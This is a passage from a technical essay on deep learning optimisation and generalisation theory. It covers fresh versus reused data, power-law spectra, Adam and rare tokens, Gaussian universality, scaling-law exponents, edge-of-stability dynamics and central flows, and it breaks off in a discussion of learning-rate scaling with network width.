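The experiment needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so the researchers used a generative model to produce 6 million similar images and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5 per cent accurate. One network made 100 passes over 50,000 images, while an identical network made a single pass over 5 million, so both took the same number of steps. The comparison stopped early if the first network's training error fell to 1 per cent. The researchers measured "soft error", one minus the probability that the network gives to the right class.

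The two versions reached similar test performance across a range of standard designs, although one had seen 100 times as many different images. For 500 randomly generated designs with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the difference was often within 3 percentage points. The match was similar for real photographs of dogs and birds, where one network reused 10,000 images and the other trained on 155,000. The second network's data were only approximately fresh, because it made nearly eight passes over them, with random alterations to each image.

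In one comparison, a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, was tested against a fully connected network that can represent everything the convolutional one can. Both reached almost zero training error, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster on fresh data, where there was no fixed training set to fit, and performed almost as well there as it did with reused data. This suggests that a theory of how fast networks learn from fresh data would explain most of the difference between the two networks. The usual explanation is instead that gradient descent steers the convolutional network towards a better solution among the many that fit the training data.

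Unexpectedly, more training data helped mainly by letting the network train for longer before it had fitted every example, though it also reduced the bootstrap error somewhat. Until that point, reusing examples was almost as good as seeing new ones. Afterwards, the network with reused data stopped improving while the network given new examples continued to improve. The two therefore differ most after training to completion, which is the case that classical theory assumes.

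The results are not a general law. Nakkiran and colleagues found larger differences with small datasets and without data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), and showed that the difference can be large even in linear regression. The two versions also differed sharply in test loss, though not in soft error, because networks that keep training on the same images become overconfident. The main experiments were all on image classification, and nobody has proved when the bootstrap error must be small.

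### Which theorems matter for large models

The NTK convergence theorems have lost most of their relevance to language model pretraining. They describe networks that fit every example, keep their initial features and train until the error vanishes, none of which happens in pretraining. Their lasting contribution is to show that gradient descent can find a global minimum even when the loss is non-convex. The kernel equation behind them remains more useful because it describes training at every moment, not only at the end.

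Bounds on the generalisation gap also matter less when training makes a single pass over fresh data. They remain useful when developers reuse a small dataset many times, as they often do in fine-tuning, and would matter more in pretraining if a shortage of new text forced developers to repeat data.

Theorems about stochastic optimisation over a fixed number of steps have become more relevant, and the Deep Bootstrap results suggest that they could also help explain some networks that reuse data. Ren's criticism is therefore right about theorems that assume training to completion, but it does not show that guarantees about training have to assume it. There is still no theorem that bounds the test loss of a feature-learning network after a given number of steps. The convex theorem bounds the loss but does not apply to realistic networks, and Wang's result, which does apply to them, gives no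 such bound.

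## Well-behaved data

The convex bound of RG/√T depends on the data through R, the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and G, the limit on the length of the gradients. If fitting the data requires parameters very far from the start, or if one odd example produces an enormous gradient, the bound is correct but too large to be useful. Ren's complaint that theorists assume well-behaved data applies to numbers like these, which are constants in the proof but may be huge in practice.

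### What the assumptions do in a proof

Theorems about learning commonly rely on some of the following:

- Independent samples: chance errors on different examples then tend to cancel, so an average over n examples is off by roughly 1/√n. If a dataset of 50,000 examples contains only 5,000 different ones, each repeated ten times, the generalisation bounds given earlier must use n = 5,000 and become about three times looser.
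- Bounded inputs: no single example can then change the loss or the gradient by more than a fixed amount. This is where a number like G comes from.
- Gaussian inputs: the mean and the covariance (a table of how each pair of input values varies together) determine everything else about a Gaussian distribution. Theorists can therefore often calculate an exact error instead of a bound.
- A target of finite norm: some setting of the parameters at a finite distance from the start fits the target, so R exists.
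- Enough examples: averages over the sample, such as the measured covariance, are then close to their true values in every direction that matters.

Text fits these assumptions badly. By Zipf's law, the kth most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed this law exactly, the most common word would make up 9 per cent of a text, and the 170 or so most common would make up half of it. The other half would be individually rare words. The word ranked 50,000th would appear about twice in a million words, so even a very large body of text can contain few examples of most words.

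Power laws also appear in the spectrum of the loss, the list of its curvatures along the principal directions. A few directions are steep and very many are almost flat. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022), in *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions*, describe this pattern as common in large machine learning problems, including image classification. But a power law summarises only one aspect of a dataset, and even Simon and colleagues, who expect a simple theory of training, concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

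### A bound that gets worse as the problem grows

Suppose a loss has N independent directions. The curvature along direction k is 1/k, and the starting distance from the minimum along it is k^(−1/4). Such curvatures arise in a simple model of text in which each direction belongs to one word, because the curvature is then proportional to the word's frequency. The loss is

½ × the sum over k of θ_k²/k

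Direction k therefore contributes ½k^(−1.5) at the start, and the total is about 1.3 for any large N.

Gradient descent with a step size of 1 multiplies θ_k by 1 − 1/k at every step. The classical bound on the loss after T steps is the squared distance to the solution divided by 2T. (This is the first term of the earlier bound for stochastic methods, without the term for noise.) Here the squared distance is the sum of k^(−1/2), or about 2√N, which grows without limit as directions are added, although the initial loss hardly changes. After 1,000 steps:

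| Directions N | Squared distance | Classical bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 199 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10⁶ | 1,999 | 1.0 | 0.019 |
| 10⁸ | 19,999 | 10 | 0.020 |

With 10⁸ directions, the theorem guarantees that a loss which started at 1.3 and can only fall will be at most 10.

A physicist would estimate the loss directly. After T steps it is exactly half the sum of k^(−1.5) × (1 − 1/k)^(2T). For large k, the last factor is close to exp(−2T/k), and a sum over so many directions is close to an integral:

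loss ≈ ½ ∫ k^(−1.5) exp(−2T/k) dk = ½√(π/(2T))

At T = 1,000 this is 0.0198. The formula does not include the number of directions, because the flattest directions add almost nothing to the loss. It works well when N is much larger than 2T. With only 10⁴ directions, it gives about twice the actual value.

The problem is partly that the classical bound is not the sharpest available. Velikanov and Yarotsky quote a version that divides the squared distance by 4eT instead of 2T, where e is about 2.718. This gives 0.18 for 10⁶ directions but 1.8 for 10⁸, which is still above the initial loss. Any bound that depends only on the distance must hold in the worst case, where the whole distance lies along directions with a curvature of about 1/(2T). Those directions are steep enough to affect the loss but too flat to learn in T steps. In the example, most of the distance lies along other directions.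 With 10⁶ directions, the flattest three-quarters account for half of the squared distance but less than 0.1 per cent of the initial loss.

Velikanov and Yarotsky found the same mismatch with real data. They trained a classifier of MNIST digits by gradient descent in the lazy regime. Until very late in training, its loss fell roughly as T^(−0.25), so halving the loss took 16 times as many steps. The classical bound falls much faster, as 1/T, but it is consistent with this measurement because the distance to the solution is so large that the bound starts far above the loss. The network still reached high accuracy on test images, despite the large distance to the solution.

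### A theorem with a better assumption

The fault in this example comes from the theorem's assumptions, and a different theorem can avoid it. Theorists can describe the problem with two power laws instead of one distance. A capacity condition specifies how fast the curvatures fall, for instance as k^(−a). A source condition specifies how the target is spread over the directions, for instance with squared starting distances that fall as k^(−b).

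Bach (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization*, proves that with infinitely many directions the loss then approaches a known constant times T^(−ω), where

ω = (b − 1)/a + 1

In the example, a = 1 and b = ½, so ω = ½, and the theorem gives ½√(π/(2T)), the same formula as the approximate calculation. With infinitely many directions, the distance to the solution is finite only if b is greater than 1. Then ω is also greater than 1, and the loss eventually falls faster than 1/T. The classical theorem assumes a finite distance, so it rules out the slow power laws that appear in problems like MNIST.

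Bach's theorem describes the limit of very long training, so it guarantees nothing at step 1,000. Velikanov and Yarotsky prove bounds that hold at every step. They assume that the part of the loss in directions with curvature of at most λ is no more than a constant times λ^ζ. The example meets this condition with ζ = ½ and a constant of 1.3, the initial loss, so the loss after 1,000 steps is at most 0.026, whatever the number of directions. This bound holds for every problem that meets the condition, and it is only about 30 per cent above the actual loss in the example.

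A realistic assumption also helps in comparing algorithms. Nesterov acceleration, a standard refinement of gradient descent, extrapolates from the two latest positions before taking each step. Bach shows that when ω is below 1, a version of it makes the loss fall as T^(−2ω) instead of T^(−ω). With 10⁸ directions, the loss after 1,000 steps would be about 0.0015 instead of 0.020.

Critics are right that the textbook bound assumes unrealistic data, but mathematicians already had a better assumption in the source condition. Using it did not require a new approach to proof. Velikanov and Yarotsky trace the condition to work that Nemirovsky and Polyak published in 1984, long before anyone trained a large network.

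The better theorems apply only to quadratic losses, and so to linear models and lazy networks, although Velikanov and Yarotsky found their bounds fairly accurate for ordinary network training too. Bach's corresponding result for stochastic gradient descent needs further assumptions, including Gaussian inputs. The squared error after a step on a random example depends on fourth powers of the inputs, which the covariance alone does not determine for a general distribution. A power law is also hard to check in the flattest directions, because a finite dataset contains little information about them. Applying the theorem with measured exponents therefore gives a guarantee only if the power law continues beyond the measured range.

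### Rare words and Adam's advantage

The average loss in the example hides large differences between directions. After 1,000 steps, the error along direction 10 is nearly gone, while the error along direction 10,000 is still 90 per cent of its starting value. This has little effect on the loss in the example, because the flat directions contribute so little to it. The effect could be large in a language model, because rare words together make up much of the text.

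In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue that the imbalance between common and rare words is a major reason for the success of Adam, the optimiser whose original convergence proof was wrong. In plain gradient descent, the step for a word is proportional to the word's frequency. A larger learning rate would speed up learning for rare words but make training unstable along the directions of common ones. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so the frequency largely cancels out.

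They first trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To see which tokens the model was learning, they sorted them by frequency and split them into groups that each made up about 10 per cent of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare tokens, while Adam made progress on every group.

This comparison could not show that word frequencies caused the difference, because language models differ from image classifiers in many other ways. Kunstner and colleagues therefore created the same imbalance in an image task. They started with MNIST's ten classes of about 5,000 images each and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying existing images and adding a small barcode in one corner. Half of the data now belonged to classes 1,000 times rarer than the others. On the original images, both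 gradient descent and Adam reduced the training loss to zero. On the modified set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves.

They found a similar pattern with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A standard network trained about equally well with either optimiser on a uniform selection of classes, but Adam did better when the class frequencies followed 1/k.

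Further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- The difference persisted when each step used all the data, so it does not come from sampling rare words too seldom in small batches.
- It appeared in a linear model with random inputs that had nothing to do with the labels, so neither a deep architecture nor the structure of language is necessary.
- Sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient, performed about as well as Adam.
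- Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved stochastic gradient descent.

Kunstner and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simple case in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes have perpendicular inputs. With infinitely small steps, the loss on a class with frequency π falls as 1/(πt) under gradient descent, where t is training time. A class that is 1,000 times rarer therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the frequency.

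The theorem explains the mechanism, but the evidence that it operates in real networks comes from the experiments. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that the simple case favours sign descent and that gradient descent could solve it in one very large step. Imbalance alone is not enough to slow gradient descent. If the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, the model learns each one separately and learns every class quickly. The experiments mainly measured training loss, though the language model showed a similar pattern on held-out text. They show that imbalance can give Adam a large advantage, but not how much of Adam's advantage on the largest language models comes from imbalance.

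### When a false assumption does no harm

A theory can also make correct predictions from a false description of the data. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) defines "performance universality" as the case where, in the limit of many dimensions, a model's error stays the same when the real inputs are replaced with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. When this holds, a theorist can calculate the error for Gaussian data and apply the result to non-Gaussian data.

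Averaging is one reason this can work. Suppose each input consists of about 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the sign of their sum. The individual numbers are far from Gaussian, but their sum is approximately Gaussian because it has so many independent terms. With unlimited data, the best linear fit to the label has a mean squared error of about 0.36, as it would with Gaussian inputs.

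Now suppose the label is the sign of the first number only. A linear function can return that number, so its error is zero. The Gaussian calculation still predicts 0.36, because it replaces two separate values with a bell curve. Both tasks have the same mean and covariance, but the Gaussian assumption fails in the second because the label depends on a direction in which the data form two clusters.

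Researchers have proved universality beyond toy cases. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) reviews results for models that pass their inputs through fixed random features. For many learning methods, replacing these features with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance gives the same training or test error. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) reports that some such predictions also hold for real data after a random feature map.

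The same 2023 paper finds that universality can fail for clustered data if the clusters have very different shapes or if the target is correlated with the positions of their centres. Even a small correlation is enough to change the error. This is a serious restriction for classification, since images with the same label may well form a cluster. However, *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown* finds that, with squared loss, the error can still match the error for Gaussian inputs even when the model's outputs behave differently.

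Matching the covariance of the data is essential, and theorists who assume that inputs vary equally in all directions lose that match too. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, studied phase retrieval, in which a model must recover a hidden direction from measurements that do not reveal its sign. Two quantities are enough to describe training when inputs vary equally in all directions, but a power-law spectrum requires an infinite series of linked equations, even though the inputs are still Gaussian.

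Random data is also limited in what it can reveal about the spectrum of a trained network. Huang and Deng describe comparisons with the Marchenko-Pastur law, a formula for the spectrum of a covariance matrix measured from independent samples. The formula gives a useful qualitative picture, but the curvatures of trained networks include more large values than it predicts. Gaussian universality is therefore a good defence of particular calculations, mostly for linear models and fixed features, but it does not show that assumptions about data are harmless in general.

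### Predicting a scaling exponent from text

If the structure of data controls how fast a model learns, measurements of a text should predict the exponent of its scaling law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attempted this for the law's data term. They used two measurements:

- the correlation between tokens that are n places apart, which falls roughly as n^(−c);
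- the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n, which falls towards its final level roughly as n^(−u).

With P training tokens, sampling noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if its correlation with the next token stands out from this noise, which requires n^(−c) to be larger than P^(−1/2). The longest useful context is therefore about P^(1/(2c)) tokens. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss is the uncertainty that only a longer context could remove:

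excess loss ∝ P^(−u/(2c))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and on WikiText:

| Dataset | c | u | Predicted exponent u/(2c) | Fall in excess loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

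They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured losses followed the predicted slopes within the margins of error, except at the largest amounts of TinyStories data. The theory also predicts how to rescale the learning curves for different context lengths so that they fall on a single curve, and the rescaled curves approximately matched. Testing these predictions is much more demanding than fitting an exponent afterwards, and it comes close to the test that Simon and colleagues set for their own programme.

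The prediction depends partly on training results. Nobody can count every possible context of more than a few tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated u from the losses of models trained on the largest dataset, then predicted how the loss would change with smaller datasets. Several different architectures gave similar values of u, which suggests that it describes the text. For WikiText, the correlations followed one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the calculation used only the first.

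The derivation is also heuristic. It assumes that a model learns to use the tokens within its useful context faster than that context grows. Measurements at distances of up to 12 tokens supported this assumption, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. In their experiments, the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

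Power laws in the data may not be the only source of scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks on graphs, which have no explicit power-law structure. A correct prediction for two collections of text therefore does not establish that the same mechanism produces scaling laws everywhere.

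The optimiser can affect an exponent too. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* measured how the loss falls with model size in models with fixed random features, using five optimisers and six spectra. With a spectrum typical of language, the exponent was about 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, a method that adjusts its steps to the geometry of the problem. Doubling the model size would cut the excess loss by 8 per cent with gradient descent and 19 per cent with the natural gradient. These exponents concern model size rather than data, so they do not contradict the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues. It is unclear whether such a large difference carries over to language models, and some recent evidence suggests the advantage shrinks as models grow.

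## Step sizes that break the stability condition

The theorems about power-law spectra assume a quadratic loss, which has a fixed curvature. The curvature of a neural network's loss usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. Above this limit, gradient descent diverges on a parabola, but neural network training continues. Experimenters, physics-like theorists and mathematicians have all tried to explain why, so this is a good case for comparing what each can contribute.

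### The descent lemma

Many convergence proofs for gradient descent rest on a result called the descent lemma. Suppose the sharpness is never more than ℓ. If the loss were a straight slope, one step would lower it by η|∇L|², where |∇L| is the length of the gradient. Curvature can cancel at most ½η²ℓ|∇L|² of this, so

L(next) ≤ L − η(1 − ηℓ/2)|∇L|²

If η is below 2/ℓ, every step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. With ℓ = 10 and η = 0.1, the loss falls by at least 0.05|∇L|² per step. At η = 0.19 the guaranteed fall is only 0.0095|∇L|², and at 0.21 there is no guarantee. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/ℓ, a traditional choice of step size.

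The proof requires the limit on sharpness to hold only near the path that training takes. Mathematicians could therefore hope that networks stay in regions where the lemma applies, but they would have to measure to find out.

### Sharpness in full-batch training

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness. Many runs used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and a small network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons.

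| Network | Step size η | Limit 2/η | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 2/600 | 600 | Sharpness rose almost throughout but stayed below the limit |
| Small network | 0.01 | 200 | Sharpness rose to about 200 and stayed there |
| Small network | 2/200, later cut to 2/300 | 200, then 300 | Sharpness settled near 200, then rose to about 300 after the cut |
| VGG, all of CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 12.5 | Training finished in 329 steps at the edge of stability |

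Cohen and colleagues call the rise in sharpness "progressive sharpening" and the phase that follows the "edge of stability". In the run with η = 0.01, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction when the sharpness passed 200, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The loss then went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. The run with two step sizes shows that the larger step size had been holding the sharpness down, and that training had not run out of sharper regions.

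The same pattern appeared in eleven network designs with two kinds of loss, in a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in deep linear networks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually fell at the end of training, as the networks gave their answers probabilities closer to 1.

Smaller steps would satisfy the lemma but make training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained the VGG network with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. To always meet the stability condition, the step size would have to stay below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps instead of 329. Following the traditional rule of resetting the step size to 1/sharpness at every step worked worse than fixing it at 1/(initial sharpness).

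### Self-stabilisation

A loss with two parameters shows why the swings stop growing:

L = ½yx² − cy

Here y is the curvature along x, and c is a small positive constant. The slope in the y direction is ½x² − c, so each step changes y by η(c − ½x²). While x is small, y rises. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude, and when |x| exceeds √(2c), y starts to fall.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same thing happens for a general loss. Let u be the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and ∇S the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. If the weights have moved a distance x along u from a point w̄ in the middle of the valley, the gradient is approximately

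∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu changes sign with x and produces the swings. The last term comes from the third-order part of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out. It contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every swing pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

Let y now stand for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and let α = −∇L·∇S be the sharpening rate, meaning how fast ordinary descent would raise the sharpness. Leaving out smaller terms, Damian and colleagues obtained

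x(next) = −(1 + ηy)x

y(next) = y + η(α − ½|∇S|²x²)

For example, take η = 0.1, α = 0.5 and |∇S|² = 4:

| Size of swing | Rise from sharpening, per step | Fall caused by the swing, per step | Net change in sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | +0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.15 |

If the swings start at 0.1, the sharpness climbs past its limit of 20 and the swings grow. Once the swings exceed 0.5, the sharpness falls, but the swings keep growing until the sharpness is back below 20. The swings then shrink and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables, the equations become those of a classic predator-prey model, with the swings as the predators.

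Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilisation. It is consistent with the descent lemma because the lemma's condition does not hold here. Textbook analyses explain why training works by requiring low sharpness from the start, whereas here the instability itself keeps the sharpness from rising further.

### Deriving the central flow

The cycles are hard to follow in detail, especially when several directions become unstable at once. In their 2024 work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues therefore asked only where the weights go on average.

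Suppose one direction is unstable. Over a short period x averages zero, because the weights swing equally to both sides, but x² has a positive average, σ². Averaging the gradient formula removes the term xSu and leaves ∇L + ½σ²∇S. If each step counts as a time of η, the average path follows

dw/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

This is ordinary descent on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty, σ², is still unknown. To find it, Cohen and colleagues used the observation that sharpness stays near 2/η. Along the average path, the sharpness changes at the rate

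dS/dt = ∇S·dw/dt = α − ½σ²|∇S|²

Setting this to zero gives

σ² = 2α/|∇S|²

With a sharpening rate of 0.5 and |∇S|² = 4, σ² is 2 × 0.5/4 = 0.25, so the typical swing is 0.5, the size at which the two effects balance in the table. The formula has no constants that could be adjusted to fit the data.

Substituting this value of σ² into the equation removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the region where S is at most 2/η. A larger step size makes this region smaller but lets the weights move through it faster. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow, but their proof covers only this smooth path, not gradient descent itself. The loss of gradient descent is higher by about σ²/η on average because its weights are mostly on the sides of the valley.

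### Unproved steps and evidence

Several steps in the derivation lack a proof:

- It assumes that the swings are fast compared with everything else, without defining exactly how long a period to average over.
- It drops all terms beyond the third order.
- It ignores the fluctuations of the sharpness around 2/η.
- It takes from experiment, instead of deriving, the fact that sharpness stops rising at 2/η.

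Cohen and colleagues call their analysis nonrigorous. They tested it on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a Vision Transformer and a sequence Transformer. The tasks were classifying a subset of CIFAR-10 and sorting short sequences.

In the Vision Transformer run, the sharpness reached its limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second direction became unstable about 700 steps later. A version of the central flow that allows for several unstable directions stayed close to the real weights, while the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which has no swings, moved further and further away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the swings, even though individual swings looked erratic. Nobody had fitted the equation to these runs, so this is strong evidence that it describes them.

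The match was worse with large step sizes, with ReLU neurons and after very large spikes. It was often worse with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. Computing the flow takes so much compute that the tests used only small networks and datasets. Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to work at larger scales because the edge of stability looks similar there.

### Theorems about the edge of stability

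Damian and colleagues also proved a theorem about general losses that applies when only one direction is unstable, the loss keeps pushing the sharpness up, and the higher derivatives are well behaved. Apart from swings of the predicted size, gradient descent then stays close to a path that keeps the sharpness at or below 2/η. They checked most of these conditions on small networks. The conditions held in many runs, but the one on the fourth derivative failed in some, especially with logistic loss.

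The theorem covers only a short period, proportional to 1/(η√α), which is about 14 steps with the numbers used above. By the simplified equations, one small cycle takes about 4.4/(η√α) steps, or 63. The guarantee therefore lasts on the order of one cycle, while the experiments ran for thousands of steps.

Proofs for simpler models can cover a longer stretch of training. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that gradient descent on it ends at a point whose sharpness is just below 2/η. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence for a model with two parameters, x and y, whose loss depends only on their product. This model is the smallest possible two-layer network. If the loss is ½(xy − 1)², both (1, 1) and (4, ¼) are minima, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 16 at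 the second. A network that becomes unstable at a sharp minimum can therefore move to a flatter one without losing accuracy.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an exact result for pairs of successive weights, w and w′. It defines a quantity called the edge coupling:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is one step of gradient descent. If the slope with respect to w′ is also zero, the next step leads back to w. The points where both slopes are zero are therefore either stationary points or two-step cycles. On a parabola with curvature λ, a two-step cycle requires 1 − ηλ = −1, so λ must be exactly 2/η. This helps to explain why sharpness settles at that value, but it does not prove that training approaches such cycles.

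In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) tried to justify the central flow more rigorously by studying a steep valley with a gentle slope along its floor. If ε is the size of that slope relative to the steepness of the sides, the weights swing at every step, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights move along the valley over about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε approaches zero, the three timescales separate completely and the average path becomes the central flow.

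Berthier's derivation matches terms of the same size without bounding the terms it leaves out, and he calls the results "conjectures with strong supporting evidence". He also notes that the prediction can fail on artificial examples, such as the loss ½yx² − cy. There, x shrinks towards zero while training is stable, so the curvature can climb well past 2/η before the swings in x are large enough to stop it.

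The original central flows did not cover momentum, which Adam uses. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived central flows for Adam and other momentum methods that tracked real training runs on several network designs. They also showed that a competing model, rod flow, follows the cycles in sharpness that the central flow averages out. *Edge Flow* (2026) starts from the midpoints of successive steps and reaches the same kind of third-order correction. This agreement makes an algebraic mistake less likely, but it does not show that the neglected terms are small, because the derivations use similar expansions.

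### Small batches and language models

Most of these results concern full-batch training. Small random batches differ in curvature, which changes the stability condition. Suppose that along one direction half of the batches have a curvature of 5 and the other half 25. The average is 15, which is stable for full-batch training with η = 0.1. But with small batches, each step multiplies x by either 0.5 or −1.5, and therefore x² by either 0.25 or 2.25. These last two factors average 1.25, so the expected value of x² grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues found in their 2021 experiments that sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value when batches are small.

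Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore tested stability directly. They took more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of language models with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at different learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, while real training continued normally.

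Many, but not all, checkpoints were close to this threshold. Runs with small batches spent less time near it or left it after early training, though Cai and colleagues had also adjusted the learning rate to the batch size. Training often moved away from the threshold when the learning rate fell, as learning rates usually do towards the end of pretraining, and did not return if the cut was large enough. Training can also go too far past the threshold. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulations diverged at about a tenth of the learning rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

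Cai and colleagues found a second way in which the quadratic approximation fails. Language models always had some directions of negative curvature, along which the loss bends downwards. If the curvature is −1 and the step size η is 0.1, the approximation predicts that any displacement along such a direction grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, or more than 13,000 times in 100 steps. A smaller step size only delays this growth. To isolate the effect of the step size, Cai and colleagues had to cancel the negative curvature by adding a term to their simulations.

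These experiments show that instability is common in language-model pretraining, but they do not test whether the central flow describes it. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the weights in small-batch training swing around any single smooth path.

### Why sharpness rises

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises. Damian and colleagues assume the rise, and the central flow uses the measured value of α. Experiments have identified some of the factors. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports more sharpening with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpening disappears if the learning rate is high enough to hold the sharpness below its starting value. The effect seems to persist at scale. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape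 Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a measure of sharpness that takes less compute to calculate, and finds that it rose throughout the pretraining of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

The infinite-width lazy regime cannot explain the rise in sharpness, because the curvature stays constant during training. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) links sharpening to feature learning and cites a proof that it occurs in two-layer linear networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpening occurs in a very small classifier with particular starting weights and step sizes of at least 0.9. In that model, training moves some examples closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss curves most, and the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. Nobody has shown that this mechanism operates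 in realistic networks.

### The value of a guarantee and the cost of waiting

Practitioners who insisted on the descent lemma's guarantee would have needed at least 50 times as many steps to train the VGG network. Theorists who insisted on rigour from the start would also have lost time. Damian and colleagues worked out self-stabilisation by an approximate calculation before proving a theorem about it, and Berthier started from the central flow and looked for conditions under which it would be exact. More than five years after the 2021 experiments, no theorem yet covers a realistic network's whole training run.

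In the meantime, researchers have used the approximate equations to answer questions that they cannot answer with the descent lemma. Cohen and colleagues used a central flow to study RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When they removed the curvature penalty from the equation, the simulated optimiser moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly. This suggests that RMSProp is fast partly because its oscillations push it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps.

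A guarantee would be most useful where the approximation fails. Cohen and colleagues report that training with a very large step size sometimes diverges suddenly mid-run, although the central flow never does, so the flow cannot be used to predict the worst failure. A theorem with conditions that developers could check might rule out this failure in advance, and could also bound how far the real weights stray from the predicted path over thousands of steps. This would matter most for the largest models, because their failed runs cost the most and their central flow takes far too much computation to calculate.

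## Whether theory has changed how large models are trained

The central flow has so far explained optimisers that engineers were already using, which fits the critics' claim that academic theory is of little use for training language models. Their main exception is the rules for scaling hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. The methods developers use are a way to test this claim.

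### Why the best learning rate shifts with width

The best learning rate for a narrow network is often wrong for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 neurons. The widest network performed very badly or diverged when trained at the narrowest network's best rate.

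They trace the problem to an imbalance between layers, which a tiny linear network shows. It has n hidden neurons, input weights u and output weights v, and it turns a number x into (v·u)x. Under standard scaling, each entry of u starts with a variance of 1 and each entry of v with a variance of 1/n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds eu to v and ev to u, where e is a number that depends on the error. The network now multiplies x by

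(v + eu)·(u + ev) = v·u + e(u·u) + e(v·v) + e²(u·v)

The term u·u is the sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n, while v·v is only about 1. The update to v therefore changes the output n times as much as the update to u. Dividing the learning rate by n prevents the output from blowing up, but then the input weights hardly change.

| Scaling | Effect of updating v | Effect of updating u |
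|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | ne | e |
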